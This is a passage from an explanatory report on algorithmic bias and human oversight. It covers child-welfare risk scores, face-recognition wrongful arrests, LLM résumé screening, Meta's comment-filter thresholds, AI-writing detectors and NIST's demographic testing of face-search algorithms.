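The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had used the score alone, investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. It would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without the tool. The teams and the score seem to have corrected different faults in each other. The score made teams less suspicious of low-risk Black families, and the teams did not treat a long history with social services as sufficient reason to investigate.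 Teams with the tool did slightly better on harm to children than the most favourable estimate for the score alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Experiments with biased advice

Controlled experiments have been much less favourable to human review. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Those who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but they did worse than the score alone and could not tell when it was accurate. When the score suggested raising a prediction, it influenced participants about a quarter more strongly if the defendant was Black.

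In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor.

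The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications, so participants could follow the AI's recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment therefore does not show that people would choose a clearly worse candidate because an AI recommended them. But employers often receive many similar applications, and a biased recommendation could then decide who gets an interview.

Professionals did no better in a larger experiment on hiring and lending. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated by gender as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair AI, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In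 interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override the AI.

These results differ from those from Allegheny and Colorado, perhaps because the human reviewers had very different tasks. Green and Chen's participants were amateurs who knew little about each defendant beyond what the score already used, whereas the social workers had experience, colleagues to argue with and a new allegation that their model had not used.

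### What makes a reviewer useful

Reviewers can correct a model most easily when they have information that it lacks. In Colorado, a child with no record but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would receive a low score, but state law required an investigation anyway. A child with a long record might score 20 even when the new report described nothing that counted as abuse. This division of labour was deliberate, and staff were trained on these examples. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, such as those where the team's notes contained words like "unclear" or "unknown".

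Extra information is not always enough for reviewers to correct a model's errors. The hospital doctors knew far more about their patients than the medical cost model took into account, yet they barely corrected its racial bias, which did not show in a patient's score. The Colorado staff, by contrast, knew what information their model used and what it left out.

Time matters too, though no study here isolates its effect. In Colorado, the benefits were concentrated in the reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, about a quarter of the total. The tool did not make long discussions more common, and teams probably talked longest about the hardest families, so this does not prove that more time would have improved the quicker decisions. During two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency, Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found that caseworkers collected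 data for algorithms and repaired the problems these caused, on top of their normal work. This extra work leaves staff less time to question a score.

Deployers also influence overrides by deciding who has to explain their decisions. If only people who depart from the recommendation need a reason or a supervisor's signature, following it becomes the safe choice. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendations worked partly by making leniency safer for judges, because the legislature that had issued the advice now took some of the blame when someone they released went on to commit a crime. A recommendation to detain would presumably push judges the other way, and that pressure would add to the harm if a model wrongly recommended detention more often for one group. Requiring a short reason for every decision, including those that follow the recommendation, would remove some of the pressure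 to follow it.

The order in which staff see information may also matter. Reviewers who form a view first can compare the score with it, while those who see the score first may look for evidence that fits it. All the Colorado teams heard the full allegation before seeing the score, so the trial cannot show how much that order contributed.

Feedback is the hardest thing to provide. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble, and a social worker who closes a case may hear of the child again only if something goes badly wrong. People who see such one-sided evidence cannot learn which of their overrides were mistakes. In Virginia, the share of low-risk defendants whom judges kept out of jail and prison gradually fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40%. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have tried the scores and not found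 them useful, but without feedback the judges could hardly know whether they were right.

### Do oversight rules shift the blame?

Many governments respond to the risk of biased algorithms by requiring a person to make or approve the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and override it, which people are generally bad at. Yet the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who failed to stop it, who may have had neither the time nor the information to do so.

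The experiments support the first part of this argument, and Kentucky shows that overrides can even create a disparity. The second part concerns incentives and is harder to test, but examples are easy to find. Foodstuffs called the wrongful ejection of Te Ani Solomon "human error", and the Home Office responds to concerns about biased face searches by pointing to the officers who check the matches.

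The child protection studies show that the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. In Allegheny, taking staff out of the process would have more than doubled the racial gap in investigations, and in Colorado it would have exposed more Hispanic and low-income families to investigation. Both agencies used trained staff who had information from outside the model, and in Colorado those staff decided as a group. A rule that merely requires a human decision does not ensure any of these conditions, because a clerk who approves a hundred scores an hour would also satisfy it.

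Green would keep people involved but require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and let the public review that evidence. The Colorado trial shows that an agency can produce such evidence during its normal work, by hiding the score for randomly chosen families. If Kentucky had first introduced its recommendations in randomly chosen courts, it might have discovered before extending them statewide that white defendants gained nearly twice as much from them.

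## How does a false face match become a wrongful arrest?

A false face match usually leads to a wrongful arrest only if an examiner, a supervisor, an investigating officer and, in many American cases, a witness and a judge all fail to catch it. In the known wrongful arrests, these people, whom police cite when defending the technology, either missed the mistake or never had the chance to catch it.

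### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In October 2018, a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A Michigan State Police examiner took a still from the security footage and searched for the face in a database that included driving licence photographs. According to testimony in a later lawsuit, the software returned 243 candidates. An old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, was ninth on the list, and the examiner judged it the best match.

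A Detroit detective put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and the detective got a warrant. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face so they could see it was someone else. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and in 2021 Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

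Nearly all of the 243 candidates had to be innocent, since only one man took the watches. Each later step should have protected them:

| Step | What should stop an error | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Staff reject unsuitable pictures | Officers submit blurred or altered ones |
| Candidate list | A threshold excludes weak matches | The software still returns lookalikes |
| Examiner's choice | The examiner can reject every candidate | The closest lookalike seems convincing |
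| Supervisor's check | A second person compares the faces | Nobody does the check |
| Line-up | A witness remembers the culprit | The suspect looks like the culprit |
| Further enquiries | Officers look for evidence unrelated to the face | They stop too early or discount what they find |
| Warrant | A judge weighs the evidence | Officers leave out facts that favour the suspect |

### From a picture to a name

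Some false matches start with the image police use for the search. New York's police inspector general could not audit the force's searches, partly because staff altered the original images before searching with them, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. Correcting an image's lighting can help, but if someone fills in part of a face, the software will search for people who resemble the addition as well as the suspect.

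The examiner's most useful power is to reject everyone on the list. In a New York case from 2025, that safeguard worked at first. A detective investigating a man who had exposed himself sent a surveillance video to the unit that normally runs face searches, which found no match. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, says that a few hours later the detective recorded a possible match and attributed it to that unit. The match had come from a different unit, in the Intelligence Division. It led police to arrest Trevis Williams (no relation to the Detroit man). "The guy they were looking for was [5-foot-6], and I'm 6-2," he says in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

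Searching again after a correct "no match" gives the software another chance to be wrong. If the person isn't in the database, each search has a probability *q* of producing a convincing lookalike, and the searches are independent, the probability that *n* searches produce at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. When *q* is 10%, that probability is 19% after two searches and 41% after five. Records need to show every search, because a match that follows a failed search is weaker evidence than a match on the first try.

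The NYPD's written policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), provides for a person to review the candidates. Yet CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that the watchdog found no supervisor's check on 8,700 of some 26,000 searches, about a third. Many of those 8,700 searches may have returned the right person or nobody at all, so the figure is not a count of false matches. The NYPD could estimate how much the check helps by comparing how often matches later proved wrong with and without it, as long as supervisors did not simply skip the easy cases. If they skipped the check more often for one ethnic group, that would also add to any disparity in the software.

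Even a complete set of checks can protect people less than it appears to. An examiner, a supervisor and a witness all judge how similar two faces are, so if one of them mistakes a lookalike for the suspect, the others probably will too. Suppose each of them catches 90% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 false match in 1,000 would get past all three. If 5% of false matches are so close that everyone accepts them, about 50 in 1,000 get through, even though each person still catches 90%.

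### Why a line-up adds so little

A photo line-up is meant to test a witness's memory. The police mix the suspect's photograph with pictures of people they know to be innocent, and if the suspect is innocent too, the witness should have no reason to choose that person. This reasoning fails when software has picked the suspect out of millions of people for looking like the culprit, because an innocent suspect may then resemble the culprit far more than anyone else in the line-up does.

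The strength of a witness's choice as evidence depends on how much more often witnesses choose guilty suspects than innocent ones:

> odds of guilt after = odds of guilt before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect ÷ chance of picking an innocent one)

Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect out of a line-up 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police suspected that person for a reason unrelated to looks, such as owning a similar car. If the suspect had an even chance of being guilty before the line-up, being picked raises that chance to 86%. But if witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, being picked raises the chance only to 60%. A detective who treats the face match and the line-up as independent evidence will be much too confident that the suspect is guilty.

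The line-up in Robert Williams's case was even weaker. The contractor knew the thief only from the footage that the examiner had already used, so she was in effect repeating the examiner's comparison. Police could make such line-ups fairer by including other people who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does, but that would also make it harder for an eyewitness to pick out a guilty suspect.

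Under Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Williams, officers may not arrest anyone based only on a face search or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they hold such a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit all cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

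Detroit police made only nine facial recognition searches in 2025, down 91% from 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. So few searches will produce few wrongful arrests even if each search is as risky as before. This makes it hard to tell how well the new line-up rule works, or how many crimes went unsolved because police searched less.

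### Evidence that has nothing to do with a face

On 15 December 2023, a police investigator phoned Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, Florida, and told him he was under investigation for trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Dillon replied that he had never been there. Eight months later, deputies arrested him at home in front of his wife, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*, whose account comes from the suit Dillon filed in June 2026.

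Police had searched for the suspect using a grainy image from a McDonald's. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%. As in the New Zealand supermarkets, the score is not the probability that the match is correct. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the Florida system, which other forces across the state use.

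The police already had evidence that pointed away from Dillon. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, they knew that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant and that Dillon lived five hours away. A search of number plate records had not found his car near the restaurant. The lawsuit alleges that officers left all this out of their arrest warrant application, so the judge could not consider it. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) reports that Dillon went to jail before the charges were dropped.

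A rough calculation suggests how much one of those facts, Dillon's distance from the restaurant, mattered. Suppose the face match left an even chance that Dillon was the culprit. If 1% of the restaurant's regulars live hours away, but half the people in a statewide database do, then the distance alone cuts the chance of guilt from 50% to about 2%. The police could not have learned as much by comparing the two faces again, because a comparison only confirms that the two men look alike.

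When police search a large database, most of the lookalikes they find will live far from the crime. Dillon's case fits that pattern. The Asian man whom British police wrongly arrested in January 2026 was suspected of a burglary in a city he had never visited. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. Distance does not prove innocence, but it is a good reason to check where a suspect was before making an arrest.

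### What the British inspectors found

After the National Physical Laboratory found racial bias in the software for searching the UK's custody photographs, ministers asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to review how forces use it. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence (information that police should follow up) and not evidence that justifies action by itself, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

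Officers understandably trust a match because it can narrow a search greatly. If the culprit could be any of 19 million people in the database, a result that gives one of them an even chance of guilt is a strong reason to investigate that person. But half of the people investigated on that basis would still be innocent, and an officer who overlooks this will treat a good lead as a solved case.

Jones told Parliament that ministers had also asked the inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. The published accounts of its review describe a risk of wrongful arrest, especially for people from ethnic minorities, but don't give the number of people harmed. Poor records would make that number hard to produce. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that police do not always log their searches, so some people may have become suspects without any record of why. Infosecurity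 Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* also reports that, in audits by the data protection regulator, forces complied with the rules less often in these searches than when they used live cameras.

The inspectors also found custody photographs that police should have deleted. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, estimated in 2023 that the national database probably held several million such images, according to Computer Weekly. If three million of the 19 million photographs should have been deleted, and every photograph is equally likely to produce a false match, about one false match in six involves one of those three million. Deleting them would spare the people pictured from false matches without any change to the software.

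### How many people, and who?

Police forces reply that a match is only a lead. New York police say they do not use face recognition to make an arrest or to establish probable cause, the level of evidence that American police need for an arrest (Gothamist, *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*). The British government says the technology helps to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). A false lead that police rule out without contacting anyone does little harm, and a correct one can clear other suspects.

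Most searches probably harm nobody. British police made almost 300,000 in a year, and the known wrongful arrests are very few by comparison. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists American cases from Detroit, Reno, Phoenix, New York, Orlando and elsewhere. But a rule that matches are just leads protects people only when officers follow it. In Dillon's case, a match allegedly became the basis for a warrant.

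Detroit's figures suggest that the risk per search can be much higher than the national totals imply. Its police made about 100 searches in 2023, since a 91% drop later brought the number to nine. They wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff that year, which makes one known wrongful arrest in about 100 searches. But one case in one year is far too little to establish a rate, and Detroit attracts attention partly because its errors came to light. It would be wrong to apply the figure to New York or Britain.

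The first six Americans known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face search were all Black. If Black people had made up 14% of those at risk, roughly their share of the US population, the chance that all six would be Black would have been less than one in 100,000. But three of the six cases came from Detroit, where more than three quarters of residents are Black. If those at risk there reflected the city's population, and half of those at risk in the other three places were Black, the chance would be about 6%. The pattern is therefore strong evidence that Black people bear more of the harm, but much weaker evidence that the software is the reason. Later known cases include white people.

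These cases also come from lawsuits and news reports, which miss anyone who never learns that police used a face search. People who plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence, or whom police question and release, may never find out. People with a lawyer or a clear alibi have a better chance of exposing the error, and nobody knows how that affects the racial pattern.

Police secrecy also keeps the total unknown. New York's police force used face recognition in 22,000 cases between 2017 and 2019 and kept the details confidential, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. In February 2025, an appeals court ordered the force to disclose documents about the technology. As late as October 2026, *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (Pinto, 2026) reported that the police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, might be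 held in contempt of court in a dispute over releasing surveillance records.

A reliable count would start with every face recognition search, including those that returned no candidates, and follow each person police investigated as a result. It would record their ethnicity, what officers did, and whether other evidence later cleared them. The audit Detroit promised Williams covers only searches that helped police obtain a warrant. It could find unreported wrongful arrests, but not people officers questioned or searched without a warrant.

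## Do settings matter in the same way for language models and content filters?

Face search software only compares faces. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do almost any task that involves text, so its deployer has more to decide. An employer that uses one to screen CVs writes the instructions, known as the *prompt*, and chooses whether the model scores each applicant, answers yes or no, or ranks several applicants side by side. The employer also decides how many people to interview, which languages to accept and when a recruiter steps in.

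Settings for language models and content filters can shift harm between groups, as a threshold does in face search, but their effects are harder to predict. Raising a face search threshold never adds false matches, whereas adding a description of the company to a language model's prompt can create a racial gap in its output.

### Ten applicants and two places

Most tests of bias in language models compare the average scores of different groups. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether these comparisons predict who loses out when places are limited. They asked ten freely available models whether applicants for four jobs were a good fit, using CVs with names that suggested each applicant's sex and ethnicity. Each applicant's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes", divided by the combined probability of "Yes"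 and "No".

The researchers then drew pools of eight applicants, one for each combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups, and selected the highest scorers, from one to five per pool. After 1,800 rounds, they calculated each group's *allocation gap*, the difference between its selection rate and that of white men.

The difference in average scores barely predicted the allocation gap. The correlation between them was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and could be due to chance. Two measures that compare the whole spread of scores did no better. When the models graded student essays instead, the correlation for average scores rose to 0.89.

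Cyberey and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the scores were distributed. Most CV scores were close together near the top, with a few extremely low ones. A very low score lowers a group's average without affecting who gets a place, which can depend entirely on tiny differences near the top.

Suppose ten people apply for a job, five from each of two groups. Group A scores 95, 93, 60, 58 and 54, and group B scores 80, 78, 76, 64 and 62. Both groups average 72, so comparing average scores shows no bias.

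| People shortlisted | From group A | From group B | Allocation gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | +40 points |
| 5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | −20 points |

The same scores favour group A when the employer shortlists two people and group B when it shortlists five.

Cyberey and colleagues recommend a measure called the rank-biserial correlation. It pairs every member of one group with every member of the other, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the first group's member ranks lower from the share in which that member ranks higher. In their CV test, its correlation with the allocation gap was 0.86. But in the example above, group A's member ranks higher in 10 of the 25 pairs and lower in 15, which gives −0.2. That matches the direction of the gap for a shortlist of five but not for a shortlist of two. An employer therefore needs to measure the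 gap at its actual shortlist size.

Small differences in scores can also matter when the employer uses a fixed cut-off. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had the long-outdated GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs on a 100-point scale. Black men scored only 0.3 points lower than white men with similar qualifications. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men would have been 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. Most scores were multiples of five, so raising the cut-off from 80 to 81 would have had much the same effect as raising it to 85.

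The length of a shortlist affects how easily someone can fall off it. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job advert. Changing the name on a top-five CV to suggest a different race or sex pushed it out of the top five 46% of the time on average. For the top 100, the rate was still over 12% for every model. Typos and layout changes sometimes had as much effect as the new names, so much of this is instability rather than prejudice. One model most often favoured white women, and another white men.

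### Same CV, different prompt

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that details in a prompt can change whether a language model favours one racial group. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, leading models recommended Black and white applicants for interview at nearly equal rates. The researchers then named the company as Meta and added a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same CVs and warnings, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points.

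Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed this gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter who checked the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

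Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by altering how the models represent race and sex internally. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually cannot do this and has to rely on the developer.

The choice of model matters too. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same prompt and 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in their names. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The extremes are about 5 points apart, similar to the difference Karvonen and Marks produced by changing the prompt, though the two tests are too different for a precise comparison.

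Researchers disagree about whether the form of the question can reverse a bias. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, tested 14 models on requests for help with rent, medical bills and education. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but disadvantaged some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five newer models. They did not find it, and none of their 36 comparisons between ethnic groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, but not in lending or triage, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk found.

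In that test, the order of the applicants mattered at least as much as their ethnicity, and whoever came first had a small advantage. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that four other models favoured whoever came last. Two of them picked the better of two CVs less than half the time when it came first. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, this kind of preference could create an ethnic disparity, because surnames that start with the same letter are often more common in some groups than in others. Shuffling the list would prevent that.

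Roy and colleagues found no significant effect of names, but they found that the same score means different things in different models. The score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model. An employer that kept a cut-off of 65 when it changed models could become much stricter or more lenient without meaning to.

A lenient setting can also hide a disparity from a test. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), most models shortlisted every applicant, so those models could not shortlist one group less often than another. Average scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. That is reassuring, but groups with similar average scores can still get unequal shares when there are only a few places, as the example of the ten applicants shows.

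An employer can also let the model decline to choose and pass the case to a recruiter. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of applicants in which one was clearly better qualified. When a model failed to pick the better applicant, it had usually declined to choose. For the median model, only 7% of the failures were choices of the weaker applicant. Recruiters could catch most of these failures if the employer pays them to review the undecided cases.

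Nearly all this evidence comes from invented applicants and simulated decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) is a rare exception. It uses data from real employers that received recommendations from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. Across all the jobs, other racial groups had lower selection rates than white applicants, but every group's rate was above the usual American benchmark of four fifths of the highest rate. These combined figures can hide large gaps at individual employers, so the researchers also checked each position separately. Employers that use general-purpose language models have published little comparable data. Simulations also leave out the recruiters, who tended to follow biased recommendations in the experiments described earlier.

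### Meta's filters for Palestinian comments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses models called classifiers to estimate how likely a comment is to break its rules. Its software hides a comment if the estimate is above a threshold, so a lower threshold hides more comments.

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and hateful comments in the region rose five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Meta cut the certainty it required there from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for Palestinians alone. A spokesperson said more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold for them to get the same results as elsewhere.

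If the classifier's estimates were accurate, one in five comments that only just crossed the 80% threshold would be innocent. At 40% it would be three in five, and at 25% three in four. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a rule that weighs the harm of a wrong flag against the benefit of a right one. Under that rule, an 80% threshold makes sense if hiding an innocent comment does four times as much harm as hiding a hateful one does good, while a 25% threshold makes sense only if it does a third as much.

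An increase in rule-breaking does not by itself justify a lower threshold, because the old threshold would already hide more comments. Meta's argument is stronger if its classifier gave hateful comments in Palestinian Arabic scores that were too low. That is plausible, because the *Journal*'s *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reports that Meta's tools had trouble with the dialect. But a classifier that handles a dialect badly will also misjudge innocent comments, and a lower threshold hides more of those.

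In 2022, the consultancy BSR, which Meta had commissioned to review its moderation during the fighting of May 2021, reported that the company had removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. That part of the disparity came from a decision about which languages to cover, before anyone set a threshold.

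Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) describes systemic censorship of support for Palestinians. The organisation reviewed 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries but acknowledges that they are not necessarily representative. The cases show that wrongful removals happened, but not how often, or how the rate for Palestinians compared with the rate for Israelis. Interaksyon reported that Meta denied deliberately suppressing anyone and said it applied its policies "equally around the world".

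The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, concluded that the company had overcorrected. The lower thresholds reduced harmful content but made Meta more likely to remove legitimate posts, according to Today in the Markets' *Meta faces accusations over content moderation in Israel-Hamas conflict*. Meta also made some errors less severe, according to a Board decision published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. When Meta's software removed a video for matching one in a bank of banned material, the user did not receive the usual "strike", which can lead to a suspension.

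Meta meant the lower thresholds to be temporary, but it had not restored the old ones by 11 December 2023. In January 2025 it announced that it would require much more confidence before taking down posts in general. It does not appear to have said what threshold now applies to Palestinian users.

### AI detectors in schools

Schools and universities use AI detectors to estimate whether a student's essay came from a chatbot, and a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces. Liang's team ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays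 by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

The likely reason is that many detectors look for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. So students could reduce their risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT, even though the detectors were supposed to catch its use.

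According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied that its own detector treated the two groups significantly differently only in texts under 300 words. If so, a school could avoid much of the problem by not running the detector on short answers.

Newer tests confirm the bias in general but find large differences between products. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises a study of 16 systems by Stowe and colleagues, in which learners' essays were again labelled as AI more often. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by academics who are not native English speakers, before and after professional editing. False positive rates ranged from zero to 100%. The same edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others, so not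 every detector penalises unpolished English.

A school that can adjust the threshold can limit false accusations, but the detector may then miss AI-written text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also describes an audit of four detectors by Jabarian and Imas. When they allowed no more than 0.5% false positives, only one commercial detector could still catch AI-written text. A limit on the overall rate can also leave a large disparity between groups. If a tenth of students are non-native speakers, an overall rate of 0.5% could mean 0.2% for native speakers and 3.2% for non-native speakers.

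A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay they submit. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a student who submits 20 honest essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. At 5%, the chance is 64%. In practice, errors probably cluster on students whose style the detector misclassifies, so the same people may face repeated accusations.

What happens after a detector flags an essay depends on the school's appeal procedure, which researchers have studied far less than the detectors. Suppose the false positive rate is 1% for native English speakers and 5% for non-native speakers. Suppose also that appeals clear 80% of the wrongly accused native speakers but only 50% of the non-native speakers, who may find it harder to argue their case in English. The school then wrongly punishes students for 0.2% of honest essays by native speakers and 2.5% of those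 by non-native speakers, so the appeals widen the disparity from fivefold to more than twelvefold.

Appeals are difficult because an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score. Plagiarism software shows the passage a student may have copied, so a teacher can check it. With an AI detector, the teacher needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation about the essay. If a school asks for this evidence before it accuses anyone, honest students don't have to prove their innocence.

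## How much of the disparity comes from the model itself?

A retailer or police force can choose its settings carefully and still harm one group more than another, because the model it bought is worse at telling that group's faces apart. Every false match starts in the software, so if the software made none, it would no longer matter where the cameras were or how readily staff believed its matches. Every organisation that uses a flawed model also gets the same flaw, and few of them can retrain the model or have enough data to measure the problem.

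### How far algorithms differ

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known evidence that the models themselves contribute to the disparity. It found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Those programs did not identify anyone, so the study does not show how often a face search returns the wrong person.

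In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, reported tests of face recognition itself, covering nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and using more than 18 million photographs. NIST urged caution about conclusions drawn from the earlier research, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, but it also found that most of the algorithms performed differently across groups. In searches of 1.6 million American police photographs, it found more false positives for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate, so buyers did not have to give up accuracy to get fairness.

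Algorithms still differ greatly in how much their error rates vary between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes searches of a database of about 728,000 border photographs. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the database return a wrong person, then measures the other groups at the same threshold. One algorithm's error rate is at most about 3 times as high for any other group, while another's is about 200 times as high for East Asian women. In 1,000 searches for East Asian women who aren't in the database, the first algorithm would return a wrong person at most about 6 times and the second about 400 times.

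Part of that factor of 200 comes from the database. It contains about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so the software has 3.4 times as many chances to find an East Asian lookalike. Dividing 200 by 3.4 leaves a factor of about 60 that comes from the algorithm. The database has only about 11,000 West African women, so the uncorrected figures understate the algorithm's disparity for them. After correcting for this, NIST estimates that one algorithm confuses two West African women about 4 times as often as two European women, and another about 60 times as often. The choice of algorithm alone can therefore change this disparity fifteenfold.

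NIST attributes these false positives to the developers, who train the software on too few faces from some groups and do not train it to equalise its errors. Better cameras won't solve the problem, because the differences appear even with high-quality portraits. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches, by contrast, depend heavily on the photograph, and that poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person can create a disparity. Deployers who take their own pictures can reduce that disparity.

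*Face Recognition*, a 2026 presentation by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, gives an example from a 2023 algorithm. At one fixed threshold, the algorithm confuses two Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons, and two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000. Some Chinese algorithms rarely confuse Chinese faces, which is consistent with training data being the cause. Grother advises organisations to avoid algorithms whose false positive rates vary between groups, and to press the developer for a remedy.

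The model can determine how much a deployer's choices matter. With many algorithms, a database ten times as large produces about ten times as many false matches at the same threshold. Others keep the rate of false matches roughly constant as the database grows, so a police force using one could add photographs without causing many more false matches.

### Two algorithms, one police database

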